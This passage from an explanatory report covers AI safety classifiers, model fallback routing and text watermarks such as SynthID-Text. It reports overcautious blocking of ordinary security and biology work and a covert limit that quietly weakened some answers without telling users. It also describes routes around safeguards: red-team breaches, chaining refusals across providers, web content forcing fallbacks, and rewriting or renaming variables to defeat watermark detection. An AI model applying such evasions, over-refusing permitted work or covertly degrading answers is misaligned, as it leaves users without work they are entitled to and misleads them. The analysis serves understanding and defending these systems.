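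Anthropic tested the whole system by offering up to $35,000 for an attack that worked on all eight questions. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious breach, which took 30 hours to develop, but no attack got detailed answers to all eight questions.

One breach is too few to rank this system against the previous cascade. At that cascade's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 breaches on average, with about a 48% chance of one or none. The result still suggests that the probe let the system use much less compute without making it much easier to breach.

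No participant in the paid program found an attack that worked against the two-classifier cascade on all eight questions. Experts outside the program later found one, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could have the same effect as a successful attack, so testing the classifiers alone isn't enough.

### When a request moves to another provider

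A request can also lose a safeguard by going to a different model. If the first model returns an error or doesn't answer in time, a gateway can send the same request to the next model on a list of backups, perhaps at another company. This fallback keeps the application running during an outage.

The prompt moves to the new provider, but some of the safeguards may not. A filter inside the gateway can check the request whichever model answers, but a filter in the first provider's service no longer applies, and neither do any blocklists and thresholds the customer has set there. For example, an application that falls back from Azure to the same OpenAI model elsewhere no longer has Microsoft's content filter. The new provider may have its own filter, but someone has to configure it before the outage.

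The same model can have different safeguards at different providers. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic updated one of Fable 5's biology classifiers on its own platform on August 6, 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms to follow. The old classifier was stricter, so a request moved to one of those platforms in the meantime risked being blocked unnecessarily. If the update had instead closed a gap in the safeguards, the request would have been checked by an old classifier that still had the gap.

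A gateway also needs a rule for refusals. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's interface returns a success status code and gives "refusal" as the stop reason. A gateway that checks only for error codes will pass the refusal to the user.

Developers can ask Anthropic's interface to retry such requests on a weaker model, but must include this setting in every request. Retry buttons and secondary agents often build their own requests and can omit it. If the setting is missing or the backup model is overloaded, the system fails closed and the user gets a refusal. At launch, the automatic retry didn't work on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, so customers there had to handle retries in their own software.

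A gateway that treated every refusal as a fault and tried one model after another until one answered would be more dangerous. If three models each independently refuse 95% of harmful requests, this gateway would return an answer to about 14% of them, compared with 5% for a single model. Anthropic's software kit can also work down a list of models after each refusal. This is reasonable if each model is less capable of causing harm than the one before, but risky if it is merely less strict.

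### Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a fallback that gives up quality for safety. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists three triggers for Fable's classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier detects one of these, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

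The reasoning is similar to that of the cascade. A false alarm gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer, so Anthropic could tolerate many of them. It deliberately blocked requests that were probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the "safety margin". At launch, the margin covered almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

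Anthropic said that the fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions. If a session has 20 requests that are equally likely to trigger it, that is at most about one request in 400. But the rate differs widely between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that the fallback occurred on roughly 8% of Fable's tasks in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's because most sessions involve neither subject.

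People in those fields complained. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable had rerouted ordinary defensive work such as incident response. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

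The classifiers also scan files, search results and other input to Fable, so text that the user never typed can trigger the fallback. An outsider who controls a web page could in principle trigger it, and the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. This could be a nuisance for someone using Claude for legitimate security work. But it is a better failure than Azure's, where an outage lets unfiltered text through, because the outsider can only make the answer worse.

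### The safeguard that users couldn't see

One of Fable's safeguards did not notify users or switch them to another model. If a request concerned cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, Fable still answered, but Anthropic limited how useful the answer was. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

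The hidden safeguard drew a much angrier reaction than the visible fallbacks. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the visible filters as frustrating but "intellectually consistent", and the hidden one as the damaging part. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the hidden safeguard "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the safeguard visible by sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time.

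Anthropic's explanation appears in full in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to find its limits, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false alarms.

Hiding when a filter has acted does make it harder for an attacker to test ways around it. But a researcher whose harmless request triggers the filter can't tell either, and might build on a deliberately weakened answer. At a rate of 0.03%, about 300 in a million requests would get such an answer, and anyone working on AI would have reason to doubt all the others. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic has kept it for a narrow set of tasks.

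### How Anthropic narrowed the triggers

The triggers first became broader. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. They returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so accepting more false alarms probably added little protection against this method.

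In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. It reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests, mostly for questions about health and basic biology. The requests that still fell back went to the newer Opus 5. These included requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional research in those areas.

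Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that drop came from Anthropic now allowing Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them, so the drop doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Anthropic wrote that Fable's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

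Anthropic has also started charging for some blocked requests. In June, it didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. By September, it charged for them in biology, distillation and AI development, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". This makes repeated attempts to get past the classifiers more expensive, but customers whose requests are wrongly blocked pay too. Anthropic says it chose the categories with the fewest false alarms.

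Fable 5.2, from November 2026, keeps its cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organizations with legitimate work in these fields to expanded programs that give vetted applicants access to Mythos. Vetting lets Anthropic relax the safeguards for the people they obstruct most without relaxing them for everyone.

Other models now use the fallback too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5.5 sends some biology requests to Opus 5 and some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 blocks attempts to extract its internal reasoning and doesn't send them to another model.

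### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI also switches models for safety, but it chooses a substitute that handles the subject more carefully. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, whichever model the user had picked. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted manipulation better. The user gets slower replies and perhaps loses a familiar tone.

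The stated trigger soon widened. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a test in which ChatGPT might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder points out that this covers far more than acute distress. It is unclear how often the router switched models.

Turley was responding to what he called strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model. Some users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve the system.

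ChatGPT switched models only for single messages, so one emotional remark didn't move the whole conversation to another model, whereas a fallback from Fable does so by default. But ChatGPT named the active model only if the user asked, and users who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask. A notice like Claude's would have told them, though it might also have felt like a rebuff in the middle of a conversation about suicide.

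By late October 2025, ChatGPT was sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead if the user had chosen automatic selection or a model without reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). GPT-5 Instant answers faster, so users no longer had to wait for a reasoning model to get the more careful response.

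## A text watermark that is switched off for repeated phrases

SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind, marks what the Gemini chatbot writes so that someone with the secret key can recognise it later. It leaves a token unwatermarked whenever the four tokens before it have already occurred together in the same response. This exemption protects the quality of the writing, whereas most of the earlier ones saved time or kept a service running. Watermarking every repeat could distort the text or lock the model into a loop.

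### How the watermark chooses a word

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software around it normally draws one at random. SynthID-Text changes only the draw. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, set out the steps:

1. The model calculates the probabilities. After "I thought the soup was", it might give "good" 50%, "rich" 30% and "bland" 20%.
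2. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the secret key, which means scrambling them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. This number is the seed.
3. Using the seed, a series of scoring functions each give every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.
4. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, so "good" will probably appear several times, and pairs them up at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score under the first function wins. A random choice settles ties.
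5. The winners form new pairs, which the second function decides, and so on until one candidate remains. That is the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. Actually running all 30 would require 2³⁰ candidates for each token, or about a billion, but software can calculate their effect on the probabilities directly. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, the watermark raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%.

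Anyone with the key can recompute the seeds and scores from the text, without running the model. For a text of *T* tokens and a tournament of *m* rounds, the simplest detection score is an average:

score = (1 / *mT*) Σₜ Σₗ *g*ₗ(*x*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *r*ₜ is its seed and *g*ₗ is the scoring function for round *l*.

Text written without the watermark should average 0.5, because its words don't depend on the key. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) gives a marked token's average in each round as (3 − *c*)/4, where *c* is the probability that two candidates in that round are the same token. Two equally likely words give *c* = 0.5 and an average of 0.625. If the model is certain of the next token, *c* is 1 and the average is 0.5, so that token carries no mark. Later rounds add less because the remaining candidates are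 more likely to be the same token.

Over 30 rounds, the average for marked text may therefore be only slightly above 0.5, so the detector needs many tokens to distinguish it from unmarked text. Under Omidi and colleagues' formula, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts needs a threshold of about 0.5 + 2.33/(2√(*mT*)), which is 0.5095 for 500 tokens and 30 rounds.

### Why repetition is a problem

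In a single round with two equally likely words, half of all seeds give both words the same score, so each keeps its 50% chance. The other half give one word a higher score, which raises its probability to 75%. Each word gets the higher score equally often, so its average chance over all seeds is still 50%.

That average assumes a new seed for every choice. When the same four tokens appear again, they produce the same seed, which favours the same word. Without a watermark, the model would make the same choice ten times in a row about 0.2% of the time. A single round with a seed that favours one of the words raises this to 5.6%, and 30 rounds usually make the preference much stronger.

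Each repeated choice also makes the next four tokens more likely to be a repeat. The same seeds can then recur in the same order, making the model write the same passage again and again.

Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta tested several watermarks in *TextSeal* (2026). They had a 14-billion-parameter model write solutions to 5,000 maths problems, then removed any that were unfinished, wrong or highly repetitive. They kept 48.0% of the solutions written without a watermark, but only 39.8% of those written with Gumbel-max, an earlier scheme in which the seed and the model's probabilities completely determine the next token. They blame repetition loops for the difference. The remaining Gumbel-max solutions were also shorter, at about 2,400 tokens instead of 3,300 to 3,500, because the filter had removed the long repetitive ones.

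SynthID-Text with ten rounds did as well as no watermark, at 48.2%, apparently without any special treatment of repeats. Its tournament leaves the choice partly random, which probably helps the model escape a loop. The 30 rounds in Google's experiments leave less randomness, so this result doesn't show that Google could safely drop the exemption.

### How masking works

Google's solution is repeated-context masking. While Gemini writes a response, the software records every four-token sequence it has used to make a seed. Before choosing the next token, it checks whether the last four tokens are in the record. If they are, it draws the next token from the model's original probabilities. Otherwise, it adds the sequence to the record and runs the tournament.

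If a four-token phrase occurs ten times in a response, the software marks the token after it once and leaves it unmarked the other nine times. The skip rate at those ten positions is 90%, but in a 500-token response the nine unmarked tokens are only 1.8% of the text.

Longer repeats leave more tokens unmarked. A passage of *n* tokens contains *n* − 3 sequences of four tokens, so each repeat leaves *n* − 3 tokens unmarked. If a 20-token clause occurs ten times in a 500-token response, the nine repeats leave 153 tokens unmarked, or 31% of the response.

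The detector can find the repeats in the text itself, so it doesn't need the record made when Gemini wrote the text. In *synthid text*, the published code, the detector leaves repeated contexts out of the average.

A model that repeats a phrase often repeats the next word too, and the same word after the same phrase always gets the same scores. If the detector counted every repeat, it would count the same evidence more than once. This could cause a false alarm when a human writer happens to repeat a high-scoring phrase.

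Leaving out repeated phrases gives the detector fewer tokens to score, but the loss in detection is modest. Suppose the scored tokens in a 500-token response average 0.52. If the scores behave like independent coin flips, the detector catches about 99.5% of such responses when it scores all 500 tokens, and about 96% when 153 are masked and it scores the other 347.

The detector can misidentify which tokens Gemini left unmarked. If someone copies only the second half of a response, the detector may treat a phrase as new even though Gemini had already used it in the first half, and then score some tokens that Gemini chose without the watermark. Google DeepMind's code also has a setting for how many past contexts to keep, so in a very long response an old phrase might drop out of the record and count as new again.

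### One token, one response or several responses

Researchers call a watermark non-distortionary if it preserves the model's probabilities, but they have used the term for several different guarantees. Dathathri and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Level | What stays the same on average | How SynthID-Text achieves it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | The probability of each next token | Two candidates in every match | None in detection, but repeats can distort a response |
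| One response | The probability of each complete response | Also skips contexts already used in the response | No marks on repeats within a response |
| Several responses | The probability of each series of *K* responses | Also skips contexts used in the previous *K* − 1 responses | No marks on phrases from recent responses, and more computation |

For one token, this means that the watermark chooses each token *x* with the model's probability *p*(*x*), averaged over all seeds. For one response, the watermark must produce each whole text *y* with the model's probability for *y*, averaged over all keys.

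A watermark can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose the seed determined which of two equally likely words was chosen. Over many keys, each word would appear half the time. But if the same context came up twice in a response, the two choices would always match, instead of matching half the time as they would without a watermark. Masking fixes this by making the second choice independent of the seed.

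Google set *K* to 1, the middle level, for its experiments. The record starts empty with each response, so if a user asks the same question twice, Gemini begins with the same seeds and its two answers tend to be more alike than they would without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this loss of variety. The loss also shows the limits of a guarantee that holds only on average over keys. A company may use one key for a long time, and that key will always favour certain words after certain phrases.

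A larger *K* would make the answers more varied but leave more text unmarked. If 40% of the four-token contexts in a second answer had already appeared in the first, setting *K* to 2 would leave 40% of the second answer unmarked. With an unlimited history, the software would mark the word after "one of the most" in one response and never again with that key, so eventually it would hardly mark common phrases. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, also warn that a larger *K* may make the watermark less effective and require more computation.

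Using more than two candidates in each match makes the watermark easier to detect, but it no longer preserves the probabilities of even a single token. Google developed this version for uses where detection matters more than quality, and chose the non-distortionary version for Gemini.

### The test on Gemini's users

Before adopting the watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini's queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Users could rate each response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Rounding could explain why the two changes differ in size, since both rates are shares of the same total number of votes.

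This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably harm ordinary conversations, because the users were real and Google assigned the queries at random. But only responses that users voted on count towards the rates, so the test is less precise than one based on all 20 million responses. Dathathri and colleagues don't report the number of votes. If one response in 100 got a vote, each version had about 100,000 votes, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.4 percentage points.

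Rare failures could therefore go unnoticed. If the watermark sent one response in 10,000 into a loop, and users gave each of those a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up, the thumbs-up rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

Google compared the complete watermark, including masking, with no watermark, so the result doesn't show how much masking helped, if at all. Votes on single responses are also a poor measure of variety, because most users never see a second answer to the same question.

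Google also ran a smaller test in which raters compared Gemma 7B's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions. The ratings showed no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The questions required explanations several sentences long, which seldom contain much repetition.

### How much text goes unmarked

Researchers disagree about how often the watermark is switched off for repeated phrases. Sander and colleagues call repeated sequences of three or more tokens "rare in practice", while Jovanović and colleagues write that the cache of used contexts "often disables the watermark". Neither group gives a rate.

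Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the texts. Jovanović and colleagues used 800-token responses from Llama 2 7B, an older and smaller model, whereas Sander and colleagues mostly cut their responses to 400 tokens and used a newer model with 27 billion parameters. A longer response has more earlier phrases to repeat, and weaker models tend to repeat themselves more.

Jovanović and colleagues also had only indirect evidence. When they tested whether someone could learn to forge SynthID-Text from a fixed collection of marked text, adding masking cut the success rate from 9% to 4%, which they attribute to the collection containing less of the signal. Tripling the amount of text raised the success rate to 15%, so masking makes forgery harder but doesn't prevent it.

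A user can easily trigger this exemption by asking for repetitive text, so *q* in the miss-rate formula is close to 1 for the repeated parts. But the user gains very little, because nearly all the unmarked text is copied from text that Gemini has already marked in the same response, and someone who wants an unmarked essay doesn't want one made of repeated sentences.

Skipping repeated phrases can leave new information unmarked when a fixed phrase introduces it. In the answers to a 50-question quiz, "The correct answer is" might come before every letter. Gemini would mark the first letter and leave the other 49 unmarked, although the letters are what the reader wants. If the model was sure of the answers, those letters would carry little or no mark anyway. Any explanations after them would still be marked wherever the wording was new.

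Contracts, product listings and song lyrics also repeat long passages, and the detector may need a longer sample of them. Still, repetition seems minor compared with other weaknesses that Google accepts. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), written for the launch of the open version, warns that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence and the watermark is "not built to directly stop motivated adversaries".

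Google could reduce repeats by using more than four tokens for the seed, since longer sequences recur less often, but this would make the watermark easier to damage. Changing one word can disturb five scores with a four-token seed (its own and those of the next four tokens) and nine with an eight-token seed. Hugging Face likewise says that longer sequences make the watermark easier to detect but more brittle, and it recommends the equivalent of a four-token seed as a good default.

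### TextSeal's second key

Meta's TextSeal builds on Gumbel-max, the scheme that seemed to cause loops in the maths test, and adds a second secret key. For each token, the software picks one of the two keys at random, choosing the first 90% of the time by default. This lets the model give different answers to the same question. In the maths test, Sander and colleagues kept 47.0% of TextSeal's solutions, almost as many as without a watermark.

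The second key also lets TextSeal mark the token after a repeated phrase on two occurrences instead of one. It can use one key the first time the phrase occurs and the other key the second time. From the third occurrence on, it has to leave the next token unmarked to preserve the probabilities of the whole response. If a phrase occurs ten times, TextSeal can mark two of the ten tokens that follow it. The extra mark matters more for a phrase that occurs only twice, because TextSeal can mark both tokens while SynthID-Text skips one.

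With the default settings, however, the extra mark from the second key adds little evidence. TextSeal's detector has no record of which key the software used, so it calculates a score for each and weights the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. If the same word follows the same context again, the detector counts the pair only once.

Meta left masking off in its main tests because it considered repeats rare. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, raters preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unwatermarked one 620 times, with the rest counted as ties. The model had instructions to write only 50 to 150 words, so this suggests that short answers don't need masking.

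Sander and colleagues did test masking on five sets of maths, coding and knowledge questions, for which the model could reason for up to 3,000 tokens. Average accuracy was nearly the same with and without it. But on three of the five sets, the results varied less between keys when masking was on, and on two of them the difference was large:

| Test | No watermark | Watermark without masking | Watermark with masking |
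|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 97.1% ± 0.9 | 97.6% ± 2.4 | 97.8% ± 0.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.6% ± 0.5 | 87.1% ± 1.6 | 87.8% ± 0.6 |

The figures after "±" are standard deviations from only five runs, so they are rough. They still fit the theory, because without masking an unlucky key can push the model towards the same poor choice each time a phrase repeats. Masking therefore seems more useful for long reasoning than for short chat answers, where it helps little but also leaves little text unmarked.

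### Models that copy a watermark from their prompts

SynthID-Text records only phrases from the response, so a phrase that first appeared in the user's prompt still counts as new. In *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking* (2025), Khachaturov, Mullins and colleagues argue that this is a gap. If a model without a watermark repeats phrases from watermarked text in its prompt, it copies the marks too, and a detector may attribute its response to the wrong model. The researchers call this mimicry. Two of the four had also worked on SynthID-Text.

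To measure mimicry, Khachaturov and colleagues had pairs of models hold conversations in which only one model had a watermark. They used Guanco, a family of small open chat models, and two older watermarks. One was Gumbel-max, and the other, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, uses the key to make some words more likely after each phrase. They set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked text and ran it on five responses at a time from the model without a watermark:

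| Model with watermark | Model without watermark | Flagged, Gumbel-max | Flagged, Kirchenbauer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Guanco 7B or 13B | 0.5% | 0.4–1.7% |
| Guanco 7B | Guanco 7B | 6.6% | 13.0% |
| Guanco 7B | Guanco 13B | 6.0% | 18.2% |
| Guanco 13B | Guanco 7B | 8.4% | 10.2% |
| Guanco 13B | Guanco 13B | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| Guanco 13B | GPT-4o | 1.1% | 1.8% |

The small models clearly copied the watermark. Given one response at a time, the detector flagged 3% to 4% of responses for Gumbel-max and 5% to 8% for the other scheme. The rates for five responses are higher at least partly because the detector has more text, so they don't prove that the models copied more as the conversation went on.

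GPT-4o hardly copied the watermark from its prompts, although the detector recognised it in 74% of those marked with Gumbel-max and 96% of those marked with the other scheme. Khachaturov and colleagues suggest that larger models depend less on the exact wording of their prompts. If so, accidental mimicry should be even rarer in the stronger models released since. However, a model or person who deliberately quotes enough marked text will still set off the detector.

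The researchers did not test SynthID-Text, and they averaged their results over only three keys, which gave widely different results. They also found that people's messages came to look more like AI text during long chats. But they measured this with Binoculars, a general detector of AI writing, so it isn't evidence that people pick up watermarks in their own writing.

### Extending masking to the prompt

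Khachaturov and colleagues propose ignoring phrases that already appear in the prompt, just as SynthID-Text ignores repeats within a response. When they tried this, the copied watermark disappeared. They also recommend stricter detection thresholds, which would miss more marked text, and longer seeds, which would make the mark easier to damage.

In their experiment, the model that copied the marks had no watermark to switch off, so the detector had to do the masking, which requires the prompt. A teacher checking an essay has only the essay and can't tell which phrases the student pasted into the chat, but someone auditing a watermark can write the prompts and give them to the detector.

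Even when the detector has the prompt, masking can discard useful evidence. Suppose a user asks Gemini to revise a 1,000-token essay it wrote earlier in the same chat, and Gemini replaces one token in 20. Only the four tokens after each change have a new context, so the detector would ignore 80% of the revised essay, including the replacements, because each one follows four old tokens. Without prompt masking, the detector could count the original marks that remain in the copied phrases, and would still have a good chance of recognising the essay as Gemini's.

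If a person wrote the original essay, ignoring the copied parts makes more sense, because they carry no watermark and would dilute the score. The choice therefore depends on whether someone wants to know which model wrote this particular response or whether AI wrote the text at all.

Gemini could also apply the rule while writing and stop marking words that follow a phrase from the prompt. This would not address copying by models without a watermark, and it would give users much more control over the exemption. At present, Gemini leaves words unmarked only when a response repeats itself, but with prompt masking, users could supply text that causes new words to go unmarked too.

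## Watermark exemptions for short text, code and passages with one right answer

SynthID-Text watermarks text by influencing which words a model chooses, so it works only where more than one word would fit. After "2 + 2 =", the next token will be "4" with or without the watermark. Short texts and computer code may contain too few choices between words for a detector to recognise the watermark. Some watermarking methods therefore skip predictable tokens, and an EU code of practice lets companies leave short texts unmarked.

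### How much evidence a token carries

Entropy measures how open the model's choice of the next token is. If the possible tokens have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Two equally likely tokens give one bit of entropy, and four give two. If one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. In code, the next token after "import numpy as" is almost certainly "np", and the entropy is 0.048 (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Invisible Entropy*).

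The strength of SynthID-Text's mark depends on *C*, the probability that two candidates in its tournament are the same token. The formula for a marked token's average score in one round comes from two cases:

- If they are the same token, the winner scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average score is 1/2.
- If they are different tokens, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so its average is 3/4.

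The expected score is therefore

*C*/2 + 3(1 − *C*)/4 = 1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4

The expected score is 0.625 when two tokens are equally likely. If one token has a 99% probability and the other 1%, *C* is 0.9802 and the expected score is about 0.505, only 0.005 above the average for unmarked text. The second kind of choice therefore provides about one twenty-fifth of the signal. Because random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of tokens, the detector needs about 640 times as many tokens for equally strong evidence.

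If a detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, then with one round it would need about 87 tokens of less predictable text to catch half of all marked texts, and about 55,000 tokens of more predictable text. Using 30 rounds reduces both numbers and changes their ratio, but predictable text still needs to be much longer.

Other watermarks have the same limitation. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) reports a strong correlation between entropy and watermark strength across a variety of designs. Dathathri and colleagues add that next-token entropy tends to be lower in larger or more advanced models, and that training on human feedback can also reduce it. An unchanged watermark could therefore become harder to detect as models improve.

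### Running without effect

When Gemini completes "2 + 2 =", SynthID-Text still runs its tournament, and "4" wins because nearly all the candidates are "4". This isn't an exemption, because the tournament is never skipped. Software with an exemption would measure the entropy first and skip the tournament if it was too low, though the reader would see "4" either way.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) compared code samples generated with and without SynthID-Text, using the same random seed, and found that the two versions were identical, character for character, in 25% to 31% of cases. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text, detection of code stayed near chance at every length tested, while detection of prose improved with length. Few of the code samples were long enough to test whether detection improves at greater lengths.

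When a watermark leaves too little trace in code to be detected, the code is as good as it would have been anyway, but nobody can recognise it as AI-generated. In Gemini, switching the watermark off for code would do little to protect quality, because its version of SynthID-Text preserves each token's probability on average.

### Code watermarks with an entropy threshold

Being able to switch off the older watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues is more important, because it changes the probabilities of the model's next token. After each token, it uses the secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and makes the green tokens more likely. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can break a program. The correct word after "return" was "sum", but "sum" was on the red list and "mean" was on the green one, so the model wrote "mean".

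Their solution, called SWEET, skips predictable tokens:

1. The software calculates the entropy of the next token from the model's probabilities.
2. If the entropy is above a threshold, the software makes the green tokens more likely.
3. If it is below the threshold, the software leaves the probabilities alone.
4. The detector later recalculates the entropy of each token and counts green tokens only where it is above the threshold.

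Lee and colleagues tested both watermarks on StarCoder, an open code-writing model. They looked for the settings that gave the best detection while losing no more than about a tenth of the working programs. The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of human-written programs.

| Test | Working programs, no watermark | Working, all tokens marked | Detected, all tokens marked | Working, SWEET | Detected, SWEET |
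|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |

For a similar loss in quality, SWEET detected at least twice as many programs as marking every token did. Marking every token more strongly improved detection but reduced quality far more. Lee and colleagues also compared settings with a detection score of at least 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, the best of these settings for each method produced working programs 8.6% of the time with every token marked and 18.8% of the time with SWEET.

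Skipping tokens makes a watermark easier to detect. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a program has 500 tokens, of which 100 are open choices that come out green 62.5% of the time. The other 400 come out green half the time. A detector that counts all 500 finds 12.5 more green tokens than expected without a watermark, which is 1.1 standard deviations. Counting only the 100 open choices gives the same surplus with less random variation, so the surplus is 2.5 standard deviations.

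As Lee and colleagues raised the threshold for marking a token, the share of working programs approached the level without a watermark. Detection improved at first, then declined because too few marked tokens were left. Human solutions to these problems averaged just 57 tokens, so there were few to mark in the first place.

In the same tests, a non-distortionary watermark left code quality intact but was detected in only 8.5% of HumanEval programs, barely above the 5% expected by chance. This fits the later result for SynthID-Text. An entropy threshold can protect quality from a watermark that distorts the model's choices, but it can't give the model more choices in which to embed a watermark.

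### What the threshold costs

SWEET's detector has to work out which tokens the software skipped by recalculating their entropy, which requires the model and preferably the original prompt. With repeated-context masking, a detector can find the skipped tokens from the text alone. Lee and colleagues found that substituting a general prompt made SWEET's detection worse, though still better than when every token was marked. Using a smaller model from the same family to calculate entropy made little difference.

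Gu and colleagues replaced the model with a 130-million-parameter predictor that only estimates whether entropy is high or low. On HumanEval, this method detected 78.7% of programs, compared with 78.9% for SWEET using the original 15.5-billion-parameter model. Detection therefore takes less computation, and a company doesn't have to give outsiders its model. Among more recent designs, *CATMark* (2025) adapts the entropy threshold to the context, and *SynMark* (2026) varies the strength of the mark with the code's syntax.

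The tokens that still carry the watermark are often the easiest to change. A large share of the free choices in code are variable names, because a program works the same whatever they are. When Lee and colleagues renamed all the variables, SWEET's detection score fell to about 0.8.

Comments are an even bigger problem because they can hold most of the detectable watermark. In *CODE ACROSTIC*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested SWEET on a small code model and detected 87.2% of its answers, but only 16.5% when they ignored the comments and explanations. Their own method marks only tokens that follow words on a secret list, chosen because many different words can come next. It detected 34.8% of answers from the code alone, but 51.2% of its programs worked, compared with 53.0% without a watermark.

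A user can easily make SWEET skip tokens by asking for predictable text, so *q* in the miss-rate formula is close to 1. As with repeated phrases, this is of limited use to someone who wants an original essay. It matters more for code, where the text a user needs is often predictable.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) constructs a watermark that needs only a fixed fraction of tokens to have one bit of entropy each, the equivalent of a coin toss. Under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, it tolerates random replacement of almost half the tokens. Earlier schemes with comparable guarantees needed more entropy per token as the vocabulary grew.

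Mazor and colleagues also explain why a watermark in text with one bit of entropy per token can't survive an adversary who chooses which half of the tokens to change. Suppose a model writes a long random series of zeros and ones. By changing up to half of them, someone could turn it into any of about half of all possible series. A detector that recognised all of these would also flag about half of all random series that the model never wrote.

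### Anthropic's account of code and facts

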